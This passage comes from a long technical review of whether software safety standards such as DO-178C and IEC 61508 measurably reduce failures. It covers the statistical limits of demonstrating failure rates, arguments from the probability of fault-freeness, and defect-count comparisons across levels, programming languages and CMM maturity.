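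Researchers might test one part of a standard by planting known faults in a program, asking people to inspect it and counting the faults they find. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) also reports an experiment on techniques rather than on a whole standard. Students are the easiest to recruit, but they may perform differently from professionals, and volunteers rarely have time for a program of realistic size. A flawed experiment can also mislead the whole field. Ben Shneiderman and colleagues found that flowcharts did not help programmers understand software better than plain structured text, and textbooks largely abandoned flowcharts. Some years later, David Scanlan found that flowcharts were clearly better, and Fenton and colleagues thought he had exposed several flaws in the earlier experiment.

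Surveys are cheaper, but they measure opinions. In one survey cited by the National Research Council, 59% of respondents said that the coverage testing required at DO-178B's level A rarely revealed errors, and 12% said it never did. They may be right, but the rule can still do some good. Rushby argued that it forces developers to write more detailed requirements.

Graydon and Holloway conclude that researchers will need several kinds of study, because each has weaknesses that another can make up for. They suggest that standards committees define what success means, that companies give anonymised records to a trusted intermediary, and that employers let engineers volunteer for experiments, just as they already let engineers review papers.

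### Whether assessors can agree on who conforms

To compare conforming and non-conforming projects, someone must first sort them. If assessors misclassify some projects, the two groups become more alike, and a real benefit may be hard to detect. Agreement between assessors is therefore a good example of a necessary condition to test.

Fenton and Page (1993), in *Towards the evaluation of software engineering standards*, could not objectively assess conformance to most of the requirements they examined. The National Research Council reported that under DO-178B, one evaluator might accept a project that met a checklist while another found numerous deficiencies in it, and that the standard included no way to settle the disagreement. In the survey mentioned above, 76% of respondents said that approving authorities were inconsistent. Extra guidance and training later made evaluations more uniform.

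Mario Fusani and Giuseppe Lami assessed software processes at an Italian research institute. In *On the efficacy of safety-related software standards* (2014), they say that standards leave developers some freedom in how they use the recommended techniques, and that each assessor interprets conformance in their own way. The managers they met tended to see a certificate as adding commercial value. Engineers often wrote the required documents late, "to show to inspectors", when they should have used them to guide the work. An assessor may then find a complete file that had little influence on the software.

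Confidentiality agreements prevented Fusani and Lami from giving much detail about actual cases. In one, people disagreed about what "Safety Integrity Level 0" meant, so some safety-related software was treated only as ordinary quality-related software. In another, an important European train project failed and lost a lot of money, partly because the railway software standard EN 50128 gave little guidance on management. They say this was their only example of a product that was declared conformant and then proved unfit for safe use. Their evidence is therefore fairly good on how unreliable judgements of conformance can be, but much weaker on how often conforming products are dangerous.

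### How many incidents a comparison would need

John McDermid, a safety researcher at the University of York, argues in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* (2014) that it is "infeasible to demonstrate a correlation between standards and accidents" because the failure rates in question are too low to measure. Safety also depends on engineers' skill, management, tools and resources, so researchers would struggle to isolate the standard's contribution. And committees negotiate the text of standards, so it does not describe what any particular company does.

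Low failure rates make it hard to test whether a standard works. Suppose two fleets fly the same number of hours, one using software developed to a standard and the other using similar software developed without it. If the standard makes no difference, about half of the incidents should come from each fleet. If it halves the incident rate, about two-thirds should come from the fleet without it. The researcher has to collect enough incidents to tell two-thirds from a half.

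Suppose the researcher uses the customary 5% two-sided significance test and wants an 80% chance of detecting a true halving. This 80% is the statistical power of the study. The usual approximation for the total number of incidents is

n ≈ [(1.96 × √(½ × ½) + 0.84 × √(⅔ × ⅓)) / (⅔ − ½)]² ≈ 68.2.

Rounded up, that is 69 incidents, or roughly 46 in the fleet without the standard and 23 in the fleet with it. To detect a smaller reduction of one-fifth, the researcher would need about 352 incidents without the standard and 282 with it.

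Daniels's 15 incidents did not come from two comparable fleets. Even if they had, a study with 15 incidents would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a halving of the incident rate. Crashes would take much longer to accumulate. The world's jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025. At that rate, a type of software failure that destroyed one aircraft per billion flight hours would take almost 590 years to cause 46 losses.

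The real requirement is probably higher. The calculation assumes that incidents are independent, but a single systematic fault can cause many of them. If 20 of the 46 incidents came from one fault, they would be weak evidence of the standard's effect on other programs. The fleets would also have to report incidents equally well, but an organisation that follows a demanding standard might report more of them. Researchers can collect enough events more easily by counting defects, which are much more common, but then they have to show that fewer defects means fewer dangerous failures.

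### McDermid's substitute test

McDermid proposes asking whether the higher levels of a standard reduce uncertainty more than the lower ones, which researchers may be able to answer without waiting for accidents. The uncertainty can be about the requirements, such as how weather or volcanic ash affects what a radar can detect, or about the implementation, such as whether the program does what the requirements say. A good standard should reduce both kinds of uncertainty, and its higher levels should reduce them further.

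To apply the test, a researcher writes out the argument behind a standard's requirements and lists the remaining reasons for doubt. In McDermid's example, based on DO-178C, the claim is that the software meets its safety requirements, and the evidence is a set of tests that cover the code thoroughly. The program might still crash in a way that the tests did not trigger. Reviewers could reduce that doubt by checking the code against a coding standard, or engineers could run a tool that searches for such errors. Each remedy leaves a smaller doubt, about whether the reviewers were competent or whether the tool works. The researcher repeats this for each level and compares the remaining doubts.

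McDermid suggested starting with an expert review. If the results look promising, researchers could run an artificial experiment, perhaps with students, and then use data from real projects. Each step is harder than the one before. McDermid guessed that some standards, including EN 50128, would fail.

Failing this test would be more informative than passing it. If SIL 3 left as much doubt as SIL 2, there would be little reason to pay for the extra work, and even less to claim a failure rate ten times lower. A pass would show that the levels are in a sensible order, but not how often software at any level fails. The experts might also share the beliefs of the committee that wrote the standard, such as that a certain technique removes a lot of doubt, and the review would then confirm those beliefs whether or not they were true. Data from real projects would be a better check, but companies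 would first have to release them.

### Studies since 2015

No study published between 2015 and December 2026 appears to have changed this picture. In particular, no published study seems to have compared failures in similar safety-critical systems developed with and without DO-178, IEC 61508 or ISO 26262. People in the nuclear industry cite the operating records of SIL-certified equipment as evidence that it meets its failure targets. These records can help show whether the equipment is reliable, but not how reliable it would have been without the standard.

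The closest large study, *sec-certs* (2023), concerns security. It used automated analysis to extract data from tens of thousands of Common Criteria certification documents and to match certified products with known vulnerabilities. It identified security requirements associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. This improves on the two comparisons in the 2007 report, and it suggests that some parts of a standard may matter more than others. But the finding is a correlation, so the requirements may not be the cause. Companies that accept the stricter requirements may write better code anyway, and some products may attract more attackers than others. The study also covers deliberate attacks, whereas the safety standards are mostly about accidental failures.

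Engineers who are confident in the standards still argue mainly from experience. *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, a February 2025 post to a safety engineers' mailing list, defends rigorous development methods by citing one company's project histories and the operating history of aircraft software developed under DO-178C. The writer was astonished that people with software expertise could still deny the value of such methods.

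## Whether an integrity level can support a claimed failure rate

IEC 61508 attaches a range of failure rates to each safety integrity level, so an engineer who relies on a level is making a claim about how often conforming software fails. Engineers who defend a standard from experience don't have to state a rate, so this claim is unusually definite and might seem easier to check.

### From a target rate to a claimed rate

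Take the braking function from IEC's example, with a programmable controller between the switch and the brake. The reasoning behind a claimed failure rate has five steps:

1. The function must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours.
2. That rate corresponds to SIL 2.
3. IEC 61508 recommends certain software methods for SIL 2.
4. The team used those methods.
5. Therefore the software fails dangerously less than once in a million hours.

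Step 1 comes from a risk assessment, which a second engineer can repeat. Anyone with a copy of the standard can check steps 2 and 3, and an assessor can check step 4 against the project's records. Step 5 needs evidence that programs written with SIL 2 methods fail less than once in a million hours. Bishop found "no technical basis" for linking the methods to that rate. At best the link could hold on average, and a particular project might still miss the target. Bishop called it an abuse of the standard to claim the rate just because the methods were used.

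Program size is one reason to doubt the link between integrity level and failure rate. Bishop says good commercial practice can achieve about three faults per thousand lines of code. The same methods would leave about three faults in a 1,000-line program and 3,000 in a million-line program, but both teams could claim the same SIL.

The reasoning can also become circular, because "SIL 2" means a range of failure rates in step 2 and a set of methods in step 3. An engineer might say that the controller "is SIL 2" because the team used the SIL 2 methods, and then read its failure rate from the SIL 2 row of the table. That would use the target as evidence that the team met it. Independent evidence that the methods produce the rate would remove the circularity, but IEC offers only industrial experience and judgement.

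Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, describe the missing step as a "large inductive gap" between the failure rate that a function needs and confidence in the process that produced its software. The gap is inductive because the evidence can make the conclusion likely but cannot guarantee it. It is large because the failure rate and the confidence involve different kinds of uncertainty. A failure rate describes how often something happens in the world, whereas reviews and test records affect how sure an engineer should be that the software does what it should. An engineer can become more sure that a rate is below one in a million hours without the rate falling to one in ten million.

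Habli and colleagues would narrow the gap with an explicit argument about the software itself, like those in a safety case. For the blade, the team might argue that the controller cannot miss the signal from the cover, but that argument would still not produce a failure rate.

### What the two standards say about software

A careful reader of IEC 61508 could reject step 5 because, as Ladkin (2015) notes in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, the standard sets no explicit numerical requirement for software. Its numerical requirements apply to whole safety functions and concern random failures, and it classes software failures as systematic.

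This doesn't remove the problem, because a brake that depends on a program cannot be more reliable than the program. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, concluded that the software inherits a reliability requirement from the function, even though the standard doesn't require anyone to demonstrate that the software meets it. They thought such demonstrations should be routine but knew of very few. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, called it astonishing that engineers who use the standard don't agree on what conformance lets them claim.

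DO-178C is more cautious and avoids an unsupported numerical claim by attaching no failure rate to its levels. According to a passage that Daniels and Tudor quote, engineers cannot use the levels in a system's safety assessment the way they use hardware failure rates, so the standard doesn't permit step 5. But the aircraft still has to meet its target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, objected that a reader can only assume that the recommended practices are good enough for that target. Without a failure rate for the software, the regulator still has to decide whether to approve the aircraft.

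### How much failure-free running a rate requires

Engineers could try to supply the missing measurement by running the software. Suppose that it has a constant rate of λ dangerous failures per hour. The chance of running for T hours without one is e^(−λT). If λ were so high that this chance fell below some small number a, a clean run would be surprising, and one could reject that value of λ. Setting e^(−λT) equal to a and solving for λ gives the upper bound at confidence 1 − a:

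λ ≤ −ln(a) / T

For 95% confidence, a is 0.05 and −ln(a) is almost exactly 3. Showing that a rate is below 10⁻⁸ per hour therefore takes about 3 × 10⁸ hours without a dangerous failure, or 34,000 years for a single copy. Hours from many copies can be added together, but a fleet that flies 3 million hours a year would still need about a century, and the software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

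If a function acts only on demand, its chance of handling n demands correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability of failure on demand. Setting that chance equal to a, which is one minus the confidence level, gives n ≈ −ln(a)/p when p is small. At 99% confidence, −ln(a) is about 4.6, so showing that p is below 10⁻⁴ takes about 46,000 demands without a failure.

The table applies these formulas to the highest failure rate in each SIL's range, as Ladkin and Littlewood do, and converts the hours into years of operation for one copy.

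| SIL | Failure-free demands needed, 99% confidence | Failure-free hours needed, 95% confidence | Years for one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 |
| 2 | 460 | 3 × 10⁶ | 340 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 |
| 4 | 46,000 | 3 × 10⁸ | 34,000 |

An annex to IEC 61508 has a similar table for judging existing software by its operating history. The table uses the strict end of each range, so it generally requires ten times as much history.

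Testing can support the failure rates in the demand column for some systems, because engineers can simulate demands. According to Littlewood, engineers ran a 46,000-demand test on the primary protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, after it was licensed. During licensing, experts had agreed that the evidence, which included extensive testing and analysis of the code, did not support the original target of 10⁻⁴ failures per demand. The evidence did support 10⁻³, and a reassessment of the rest of the plant showed that this would be enough.

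The rates in the hourly column are much harder to demonstrate by testing. Thomas thought that even heroic testing was unlikely to show a failure rate better than 10⁻⁴ per hour at 99% confidence, which takes more than five years of continuous running. A rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour is ten times the highest rate SIL 1 allows.

Two papers from 1993 made the wider problem well known. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With ten copies on test, the expected time to the first failure would be 114,155 years. Later writers often quote this figure for a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, which gives the same number if only one copy is tested.

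Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean test says about the future. For an observer who starts with no useful beliefs about the failure rate, the chance that a program which has run for t₀ hours without failing will survive another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure and a one-in-ten chance of running another 9,000. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, it would first have to be observed running for a billion hours without failure.

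Littlewood and Strigini show why targets like 10⁻⁹ failures per hour can be reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But the evidence needed for approval, showing 10⁻⁹ at 95% confidence, would take 3 billion hours of flight, and a fleet of that size might fly only some 90 million hours in its whole life, about 3% of that total.

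Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that cheap simulation had made very long tests feasible for some systems. The main doubt in those cases is whether the simulated inputs are realistic and whether the checking program detects every wrong answer. They also complained that other writers had credited them with a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. They had never set one, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for.

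### Why finding and fixing faults doesn't help enough

Developers usually test a program, fix the faults they find and test it again, rather than running a finished version unchanged for years. The time between failures usually grows as they do this. Statistical models can project this trend forward, which seems to avoid the long wait.

Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment, in which a program failed on 98% of its inputs after programmers had removed one bug and on fewer than 0.1% after they had removed six. To meet the one-in-a-billion target for a ten-hour flight, a flight control program that handles ten inputs a second would have to fail on fewer than about three in a quadrillion (10¹⁵). If the trend continued, programmers would reach that rate after removing 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

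The trend slows because testing finds the most frequent faults first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing each one improves the program less. Littlewood reproduces data on several large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the earlier record doesn't limit how bad that fault could be. Littlewood conservatively advises treating a repaired program as a new one and starting the count again from zero.

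### Whether software has a failure rate

All these calculations assume that software has a meaningful probability of failure. Daniels and Tudor think it usually doesn't. The standard model treats each use of a program as an independent trial with the same chance of failure, like tosses of a biased coin. They call this use of the model "fundamentally flawed" because programs, unlike coins, store information. Suppose a program adds one to a counter each time it runs, and the counter overflows after 65,535 runs. The program will work until then and fail on the next run, much like the program in their leap-year example.

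They also object to adding up operating hours across copies. A million copies that each run for an hour give a million hours of experience, but no evidence about what happens in the second hour. A small change in use can also expose a fault that years of operation never revealed, as happened when Ariane 4 software flew on Ariane 5.

Littlewood replies that "systematic" describes how a fault causes a failure, and that the timing of failures is still uncertain. For example, the blade controller might miss the cover signal every time someone lifts the cover within ten milliseconds of switching on the power. Nobody knows when an operator will next do that, but if it happens on one lift in 10,000, the probability of failure on demand is 10⁻⁴.

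Ladkin and Littlewood put this idea more formally. Let C(d) be 1 if the program handles input d correctly and 0 if it does not, and let P(d) be the chance that d is the next input. Then

probability of failure on demand = Σ P(d) × [1 − C(d)],

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. C is completely fixed, and all the randomness is in P. It follows that a program has no failure rate by itself. If operators in another factory lift the cover too early on one lift in 100, the same controller becomes a hundred times less reliable without any change to its code.

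This answers the example of the counter fairly well. The formula requires the program's output to depend only on its present input. If the program carries information from one use to the next, Ladkin and Littlewood treat everything from start-up to shutdown as a single input. The 65,535 successes are then part of one trial, and one successful trial justifies very little confidence. Likewise, a million one-hour runs are trials of only the first hour of operation.

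But Ladkin and Littlewood concede a lot in practice. They consider a client who wants to run a SIL 3 function on an operating system with about 100 million failure-free hours in its logs, more than the table requires. They reject the claim because hardly any sequence of inputs from start-up to shutdown occurs twice, and the figures hold only if future inputs have exactly the same distribution as past ones. They also require that someone has noticed every failure and that no unknown influence has affected the record. In one assessment, the developer said that the software didn't depend on satellite navigation signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a jammer. Ladkin points out that the annex to IEC 61508 nevertheless recommends the statistical approach as particularly suitable for operating systems.

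Even a small departure from independence can matter greatly. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which one failure makes another more likely on the next demand. Suppose a program fails on 1% of demands. If its failures are independent, it has about a 1% chance of passing 460 tests in a row, which is why 460 clean tests give 99% confidence that a program's failure rate is below 1%. If its failures instead come in runs averaging 1,000 demands, their formula gives the same program a 98.5% chance of passing all 460 tests, because the tests will probably fall between two runs. Passing them is then almost no evidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

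Ladkin and Littlewood seem to be right that software failures can have probabilities, and Daniels and Tudor are right that engineers can seldom justify the simple model behind the usual figures. The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Daniels and Tudor allow that the model may suit a simple interlock that stores no information, and Ladkin and Littlewood's best examples are nuclear protection systems that reset themselves after every demand. Neither side thinks that anyone can demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour before an aircraft enters service.

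They disagree about what to do next. Daniels and Tudor would rely on mathematical proof of the code, better requirements, and almost 30 years of good experience with DO-178B and DO-178C. Littlewood and Strigini answer that refusing to state a probability doesn't remove the uncertainty. Engineers who favour different practices can settle the matter only by asking which practices make accidents less frequent, and that is a question about probabilities.

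### What one SIL 1 project achieved

Operating records could show whether SIL-rated equipment meets its targets, but hardware and software failures must be counted separately. Hardware is easier to assess because a thousand identical valves running for ten years accumulate about 88 million operating hours, and each worn-out valve is more or less a separate event. A good record for the valves doesn't show whether the program that closes them is reliable. If an operator counts both kinds of failure together, reliable valves can make the software methods look effective.

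For software, Bishop compares a SIL 1 project's likely failure rate with its target. The comparison uses a worst-case theory that Bishop developed with Robin Bloomfield. Suppose that testers run a program for T hours and fix each fault the first time it causes a failure. A fault that causes φ failures per hour has a chance of e^(−φT) of escaping the test, so on average it adds φe^(−φT) to the failure rate afterwards. Frequent faults probably won't escape, and very rare ones add little if they do. The worst case lies in between, at φ = 1/T, where the fault adds 1/(eT). With N faults, the failure rate after testing is therefore at most

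λ ≤ N / (eT), where e ≈ 2.718.

Developers had found 25 dangerous faults in this 200,000-line program. From the rate at which they were finding faults, Bishop estimated that one or two dangerous ones remained when the last testing period began. That period lasted 1,060 hours, so the formula gives a worst-case average of 1,440 to 2,880 hours between dangerous failures. SIL 1, the least demanding level, requires at least 100,000 hours, which is 35 to 70 times longer.

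The equipment then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, which fits Bishop's view that the estimate was cautious. On a more generous assumption, which Bishop admits is unjustified, the average time between dangerous failures could be as long as 14,000 hours, still well short of SIL 1. But 3,000 hours is too short to show whether the program met SIL 1. A program that just met SIL 1 would have a 97% chance of running that long without a dangerous failure, and one that averaged 2,880 hours between dangerous failures would have a 35% chance. Bishop says the project's data are fairly typical of SIL 1 developments, but the detailed figures come from one system. That system was acceptable for its purpose because protection outside the software made most dangerous failures harmless.

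Some software achieves very low failure rates. Habli and colleagues cite case studies from 1996 in which operating data suggested fewer than one failure in ten million hours. Those figures became available only after the software had been approved and used for a long time.

Critics draw different conclusions from this mismatch. Thomas wanted to abandon SILs, arguing that engineers given an impossible target will focus on satisfying the standard instead of on safety. Thomas would raise the permitted failure rates and accept only independently reviewed proof or statistically valid testing as evidence, unless an exception is openly agreed. Bishop would keep the levels but redefine what they mean for software. If testing lasts 10,000 hours, the same formula implies that SIL 1 software needs at least a 73% chance of containing no dangerous fault, and SIL 4 software at least 99.97%. A developer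 would then have to show that the chosen methods can achieve the required probability.

### The chance that software has no dangerous faults

Bishop's proposal leads to the best defence of process evidence. Reviews, analysis and proof are used to find faults, and they provide little evidence of how often a remaining fault would cause a failure. They may still support a claim that the program is "perfect", an idea Rushby used to estimate how much credit DO-178B deserves. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that good practice is "evidence for probability of perfection", and that standards which tie good practice to a failure rate confuse that probability with the failure rate.

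Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, built a theory of certification on this idea. Let p be the probability that the software is perfect in this sense, and let q be the chance that it fails on a given demand if it is not. The probability of surviving n demands is then

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ.

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. If the process justifies a p of 0.99, the software has at least a 99% chance of never failing seriously, however many flights it makes. No feasible amount of testing could support such a claim by itself.

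Operation without failures can strengthen the claim further. Suppose p, the probability that the software is free of dangerous faults, starts at 90%, and a faulty program would fail on one demand in 1,000. After 4,600 demands without a failure, p rises to 99.9%, because a faulty program would probably have failed by then. If a faulty program would fail on only one demand in 100,000, the same test raises p to just 90.4%.

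An assessor usually won't know how often a faulty program would fail, but can assume the failure rate that gives the worst prediction. The next table uses the worst-case rate for each future period, for software that has a 90% chance of being free of dangerous faults and has run for some period without a dangerous failure. The last column uses Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no prior evidence.

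| Future running time, compared with the clean run so far | Chance of no dangerous failure, starting from 90% | Chance of no dangerous failure, with no prior evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The same | at least 97.4% | 50% |
| 10 times as long | at least 92.7% | 9.1% |
| 100 times as long | at least 90.5% | 1.0% |

These figures are based on the assumptions that the 90% is justified, that a faulty program fails at a constant rate, that future use resembles past use, that someone would have noticed any dangerous failure, and that nobody changes the software. If these assumptions hold, process evidence greatly changes long-term predictions.

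Knowing that nine programs in ten never fail doesn't establish an integrity level. If the other 10% would fail dangerously once in 10,000 hours, the average rate over all the programs is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, which only just reaches SIL 1. The assessor has to decide whether a claim about faults or a claim about failure rates matters for the system in question.

Rushby and colleagues think the argument explains how aircraft certification works in practice. An aircraft type may make only about 1,000 test flights before approval, and the fleet may eventually make 100 million or more. But at first the regulator needs confidence only in the next six months, when few aircraft are in service. If those months pass without a serious failure, that record supports confidence in a longer period with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical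 Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar staged deployment for driverless vehicles, called "confidence bootstrapping". Early passengers bear more of the uncertainty than later ones, and after each significant software update it is unclear how much of the old record still counts as evidence.

Process evidence can also support a failure rate directly in a system with a simple backup. Suppose a complex main channel fails on one demand in 1,000, and the backup is simple enough that engineers put the chance of any flaw in it at one in 1,000. The system fails only if both channels fail. Even if a flawed backup always fails when the main channel does, the chance that both fail is at most one in a million, apart from causes that affect both at once. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* works through this case and adds an allowance of 10⁻⁵ for common causes,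 such as a requirement that both teams misunderstood. This brings the total to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, almost all of it from common causes. The two modest claims support this fairly strong one only because the backup is simple and the engineers have justified the allowance for common causes.

### Where the starting probability would come from

The fault-freeness argument depends on the starting probability, and a number such as 90% can be as unsupported as a SIL's failure rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests looking at similar systems that passed similar checks and counting how many turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. The starting probability would then be based on what the process has produced.

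A method's good track record gives only limited confidence that it will succeed again. If a method has succeeded on all n of its previous projects and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it will succeed next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%, and reaching 99% takes 98 in a row. This estimate applies only if the projects are similar enough to compare, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software. Each success also takes years to confirm, since a program that has not yet failed may still contain a rare fault.

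Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers, for each group of DO-178C objectives, how many of 100 conforming systems they expect to ever fail because of the kind of flaw those objectives address. They would compare the answers with the number of systems in service that have never had such a failure. They admit that certifiers may be overconfident and that service records cover systems of very different ages.

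Newer methods need less from the assessor. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025), the assessor states only a few beliefs, such as a 90% chance that the failure probability is below a certain value. The method then calculates the most pessimistic prediction consistent with those beliefs and the test results. This prevents convenient assumptions from entering unnoticed, but it can't show that the stated beliefs are true. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, an assessor is 90% confident that the failure probability is below 10⁻³, partly because the project had to meet SIL 3. That reasoning is a more cautious version of step 5.

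A long test without failures doesn't remove the need for this starting evidence either. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that the software may have passed because all the test inputs were easy, or because the program that generated them never produced the kind that causes failure. More tests of the same sort would pass for the same reason. The assessor needs other evidence to rule these explanations out. Companies could collect some of it fairly cheaply, for example by recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" about a program later turned out to be false. Littlewood and Strigini looked back in 2011 on two decades of progress in formal methods and found that nobody was collecting this data.

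## Whether stricter process leaves fewer defects

A standard's levels could be useful even if their failure rates are not, provided that software built to a higher level reliably contains fewer dangerous faults. A regulator could then sensibly demand a higher level where more lives are at stake, without knowing how often any of the programs would fail. McDermid asked in *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?* (2001) whether anyone could find a "genuine variation in risk with level". That same year, he and David Pumfrey, a colleague at York, questioned the value of the coverage testing that DO-178B requires at level A.

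Accidents are rare and companies guard their failure data closely, so operating experience can't settle whether stricter process reduces failures. Researchers have mostly counted defects instead.

### Avionics code at levels A and B

The closest thing to a direct comparison of levels comes from British military aircraft. Britain's Ministry of Defence has had independent analysts examine safety-critical avionics code after its developers finished it. Andy German of QinetiQ, a defence research company that advises the ministry on certification, summarised the results in 2003 in CrossTalk, an American journal of defence software engineering. The programs ranged from 3,000 to 300,000 lines of code and controlled systems including engines, fuel, flight surfaces and anti-skid brakes.

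The analysts used static analysis. Simple tools check, for example, that a program never reads a variable before giving it a value. More powerful tools work out what each path through the code calculates, and an analyst compares the result with the specification. The analysts also read through the code themselves and found about 60% of the anomalies that way.

DO-178B requires level A code, but not level B code, to undergo tests that satisfy modified condition/decision coverage, the very thorough criterion that Rushby defended. German found no significant difference in anomaly rates between the two levels. If the extra testing caught the same kinds of flaw as static analysis, developers would have fixed those flaws before the analysis, which would then have found fewer in level A code. German concluded that even the most extensive testing doesn't remove the flaws that static analysis finds.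 The extra tests may still catch other faults, such as errors that the compiler introduces, which an analysis of the source code can't detect.

German also reported surprising amounts of dead code (code that can never run) in programs developed to both levels. Coverage testing is supposed to reveal unwanted code, so some developers either missed the dead code or found it and left it in. Either way, the standard achieved less in practice than its written requirements would suggest.

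The comparison has serious limits. German doesn't say how many programs were at each level or give an anomaly rate for either, so readers can't tell how large a difference might have gone unnoticed. A level B team also does most of what a level A team does, so a comparison with level D, which has fewer than half of level A's objectives, would be much more informative.

Most importantly, an anomaly is only a suspected flaw, and only about 1% of these anomalies had safety implications. Suppose that level B code has 25 anomalies per thousand lines, German's average for Ada programs, and that 1% of them matter for safety. If level A halved the safety-related anomalies, a researcher would need about 184,000 lines of code at each level to have a good chance of detecting the difference, by the same calculation as for the two aircraft fleets. Level A could therefore usefully reduce the few anomalies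 that matter for safety without changing the total much.

A study of that size would have been feasible. *Software Hazard and Safety Analysis* (McDermid, 2002) describes static analysis of about 550,000 lines of code for one aircraft, the C-130J military transport. Its developers had written all of this code to DO-178B. The analysts initially found around 50 potentially safety-critical anomalies, about one per 11,000 lines, which the developers removed in later versions. German cites work on the same aircraft, so the two sets of results may overlap.

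Thomas lists some of the safety-related anomalies that analysts found in level A and B code, including warnings that the software failed to send, misleading data on displays, and processes that did not disengage when they should have. These show that conforming code can contain flaws worth fixing, and that a technique DO-178B did not require can find some of them. Thomas also said that the practices for higher SILs had not affected defect rates. German's comparison can't support that, because it covered only two DO-178B levels, and those levels aren't SILs.

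### Programming languages and coding rules

German found much larger differences between programming languages than between levels. The table gives anomalies per thousand lines of code for four of the languages. SPARK is a restricted version of Ada that leaves out features that make programs hard to analyse.

| Language | Worst | Average | Best, from automatically generated code |
|---|---|---|---|
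| C | 500 | 26 to 167 | 12.5 |
| Pascal | 167 | 50 | not given |
| Ada | 50 | 25 | 4.8 |
| SPARK | not given | 4 | not given |

On average, Ada programs had about six times as many anomalies per line as SPARK programs, and C programs had between 6 and 42 times as many. Some of this gap comes from how the analysts measured it. SPARK comes with its own static analysis tools, so its developers had probably already removed many of the anomalies the analysts were looking for. That is a real benefit, but it doesn't mean SPARK programs had only a sixth as many faults of every kind. Companies that choose SPARK may also be unusually careful, and a line of C may do more work than a line of SPARK. Automatically generated Ada came close to SPARK's average, which is another reason not to credit the language alone.

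A developer who has to use C can instead forbid its more dangerous features, for example by following MISRA C, a set of rules originally written for car software. IEC 61508 highly recommends coding standards even at SIL 1. According to German, experts had suggested some 220 rules for C, compared with about 80 for the 1983 version of Ada, though the longer list may only mean that C has more features to forbid.

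Some evidence suggests that strict rules can reduce defects. In *Taking Software Seriously*, Ladkin (2005) cites Les Hatton, a software researcher who achieved about 0.24 failures per thousand executable lines of C code under a demanding set of procedures called "Safer C". Praxis, the British company that supplied the SPARK tools, recorded 0.22 defects per thousand lines on a system that helps helicopters land on ships, and 0.04 on a later smart card project. Ladkin and three other specialists had agreed that good practice at the time meant fewer than one defect per thousand delivered lines.

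Hatton's figure is close to the helicopter system's, which suggests that a disciplined C programmer can do about as well as a good SPARK team. The comparison is rough, because Praxis counted comments and annotations as lines and Hatton didn't. Hatton and Praxis were also among the best in the field, so their results may be due as much to skill as to rules. Neither German nor Ladkin reports which rules prevented faults. That matters for a long list like MISRA C, because rewriting working code to satisfy a useless rule may introduce a new fault.

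### Twenty years at one software developer

The largest study of process and defects concerns the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), which the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed to grade how organisations produce software. It has five levels:

- Level 1: people work in an ad hoc way, and any set processes are not used uniformly.
- Level 2: the organisation uses the same processes consistently, with limited training and few written standards.
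- Level 3: it has defined standards and mandatory training.
- Level 4: it measures its processes and products.
- Level 5: it uses those measurements to keep improving.

Researchers can use CMM levels to study whether developers leave fewer serious defects when they work in a more disciplined way. However, the CMM isn't a safety standard, and its levels describe organisations, whereas a SIL or a DO-178 level describes what one piece of software needs.

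*Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* (Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, 2012) studied a company that spent 20 years building an inventory management system of 7.7 million lines of code for one customer. The company rose from CMM level 1 to level 5 while developing it. Of the 7,545 recorded defects, developers and the customer found 6,190 in testing, and users found the other 1,355 in production.

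Harter and colleagues called a defect severe if it crashed the program or stopped an important function from working, and minor if it caused inconvenience or looked wrong. About 58% of the development defects and 61% of the production defects were severe. They modeled the chance that a defect was severe, using the project's CMM level, size, complexity and how ambiguous its requirements were. For an average project, each additional CMM level was associated with a drop in the share of severe defects of about 2.7 percentage points in development and 14 in production.

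The averages conceal large differences between projects. These are the model's predictions for the share of defects that are severe:

| Defects | Type of project | At CMM level 1 | At CMM level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Large | 68.85% | 44.26% |
| Development | Small | 58.10% | 61.27% |
| Development | High complexity | 65.84% | 45.38% |
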